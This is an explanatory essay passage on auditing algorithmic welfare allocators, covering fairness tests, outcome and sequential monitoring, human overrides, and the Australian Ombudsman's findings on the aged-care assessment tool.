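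The last test follows from a theorem that Hall and colleagues present. If a ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, Independence and continuity, it depends only on people's welfare numbers, so two plans with the same numbers must rank equally. This test is especially useful for language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a request. Their answers also vary between runs, so a single pass is weak evidence. If a model passes 100 out of 100 independent runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3% of the time on that case.

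A points formula usually takes questionnaire answers instead of welfare numbers, so the auditor has to test it with invented clients. Two clients with the same answers but different names should get the same result. Adding a second fall to a client's record should never lower her funding.

### Checking what happens to clients

A program can pass all these tests and still fail the people it serves, because the tests don't check whether its welfare numbers are right. The auditor therefore has to find out who is worst off after the allocation, looking at individuals as well as averages. If the welfare of A, B and C changed from 50, 40 and 30 to 60, 40 and 20, the average would still be 40, but C would have lost a third of her welfare.

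She also has to include people who are still waiting. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says that on 30 June more than 390,000 Australians had ongoing home-care packages, while over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help they had been approved for. More than 6,400 had died while waiting, according to figures from earlier in the year. Many of them might have died anyway, but a check that covered only people with packages would have missed them all.

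Then the auditor should ask whether the welfare measure predicts how people fare. Hindustan Times describes the best method for a tool like the Australian one. Researchers assess many people, see what care they need, and then find out whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes at each level of need. People with high scores may do well because the system gave them more care, so the auditor should compare people who had the same score and the same amount of care. If one group still does worse, the score probably understates that group's needs, as the American hospital's spending figures did.

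An error of one funding level in the Australian program changes funding by between about 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The assessment uses 11 tools, and according to Hindustan Times, their errors compound. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so only a comparison with outcomes would show the net effect.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often an allocator errs, because people mostly appeal when they think a result is wrong, and some who get a wrong result never do. Aged Care Guide reported in July 2026 that reviewers had affirmed 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. To estimate the overall error rate, the authority could have experts reassess a random sample of clients without seeing the program's answer. A sample of 400 would give a margin of about five percentage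 points either way.

### Monitoring without too many false alarms

The authority will probably want to check the lowest welfare level regularly instead of waiting for an annual audit, but repeated checks with standard statistical methods make false alarms more likely. A standard 95% confidence interval calculated once has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the auditor recalculates it every week as data accumulate, and raises an alarm the first time it excludes the level the authority promised, the chance of a false alarm within a year is about 32%.

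The ranges that Pardeshi and colleagues use for learning who benefits, called confidence sequences, avoid this problem. They are wide enough at every point in time that the chance of any of them ever missing the true value stays below a set limit, such as 5%. The auditor can therefore act as soon as a range excludes the promised level.

As before, calculating the criterion's score with everyone at the bottom of their range gives a lower limit, and calculating it with everyone at the top gives an upper limit. This works for any criterion whose score never falls when someone's welfare rises. Suppose the authority chose Q because it expected the lowest level to be 30, and after six months the ranges for average welfare are 44 to 56 for A, 35 to 44 for B and 22 to 28 for C. The lowest level is then between 22 and 28, below the expected 30, so she can report that the service is falling short.

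For the combined range to be 95% reliable, each of the three individual ranges must be about 98.3% reliable, because any of them could be wrong. With 1,000 clients, each range would have to be 99.995% reliable, which makes the ranges wider and the alarm slower.

The method concerns averages, so it would not reveal a single week in which C had no visits. It also assumes that those averages do not change, so the auditor might restart it every quarter with new data. Each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of one over the year below 5%, she would have to limit the chance in each quarter to 1.25%.

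An alarm doesn't reveal the cause. If C's welfare has fallen, she may be frailer, the budget may have shrunk, or someone may have changed the program. Repeating the tests with invented cases would show whether the rule has changed.

### What the Australian Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published his report on the aged-care assessment tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries become a result, and he said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. Assessors also had no legal power to replace a result, even if they considered it clinically inappropriate.

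A year earlier, an official had written in an internal department email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. That can be true, since equations of this kind are easy to inspect for someone who has them, but the public did not have them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce results. The department could settle this by giving outside experts a few hundred anonymised assessments and checking whether they arrive at the same funding levels.

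The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The trial data also had gaps. In the department's papers, the consultants Taylor Fry noted that assessors had used the depression and incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. That is at most about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it directly determine funding. They did not examine whether the system could operate without a human decision-maker.

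Checks on the people using the tool were also weak. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not confirmed that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An auditor could use a cluster of complaints about the same disease to decide what to examine, although a single complaint cannot show that the algorithm is wrong.

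The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for blaming wrong results on assessors while forbidding them to correct the output. The department could test its explanation by having two assessors visit the same clients separately. If their entries often differ, data entry is part of the problem. If their entries agree and both think the result is wrong, the fault is more likely in the questions or the formula.

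### What an override changes

An override can correct the welfare measure, which leaves the criterion in place, or it can replace the criterion. Suppose an assessor finds that the questionnaire missed B's falls, and that B's welfare is 25 points lower than recorded under every allocation. B would then have 35 under P, 15 under Q, 25 under R and 0 under S. If the authority enters the correction and runs the program again, the program still follows maximin but switches from Q, where the lowest level is now 15, to R, where it is 20.

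If an official instead gives B extra hours without running the program again, nobody has compared B's gain with what the other clients lose. Assessors meet one client at a time, so they see whom an override helps but not who loses by it. If a fixed budget were split equally among clients and overrides then raised funding by 10% for a fifth of them, the others would each lose 2.5%.

This is the best argument for the department's policy, which the department defends as a way to give people consistent and equitable results. Since November 2025, its guidance has allowed overrides only for certain short-term programs and residential care, and assessors must accept the result for ongoing home support. But a consistent rule also repeats its mistakes, so if the questionnaire misses B's falls, it will probably miss other people's too.

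The Ombudsman recommended letting officials override a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The first ground mainly concerns measurement errors. The best-interests ground could justify almost any increase, because more care is in most clients' interests, and it gives officials no way to decide between two people who need the same hours. An authority with a fixed criterion could let assessors correct a client's welfare score, with written reasons, and have the program recalculate everyone's allocation.

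Assessors' reasons for overriding a result would also be useful evidence for an audit. The Australian software already prompts assessors for them, and the department said it would monitor overrides to manage those that did not follow its guidance. The department could use the same records to identify which needs the tool tends to miss.

### Duties of explanation and review

In Australia, a client has 28 days after receiving a funding classification to ask the department to review it. To use this right effectively, she needs to know which answers led to the result. The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated people's welfare debts, had already recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a route to review, public access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman said the department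 had not complied with these recommendations.

An opposition senator's bill would let assessors change inaccurate results, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). A Senate committee later also called for a human override. The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. An independent review is due to report in the first half of that year.

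France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, says that human control of public algorithms must be real and meaningful, and that people must be able to understand decisions in order to challenge them, according to SocialMag. An assessor who can enter answers but never change the result seems unlikely to meet that standard.

An authority also has to keep its program in line with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines another Australian system, which automatically cancelled job seekers' benefits. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that cancellations under one section of the law were unlawful because the computer system had not been updated when the legislation changed. An allocator can fail in the same way if a legislature replaces the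 sum criterion with maximin but the program keeps the old objective. It would keep choosing P, and its records would look normal to anyone who did not compare them with the new law.
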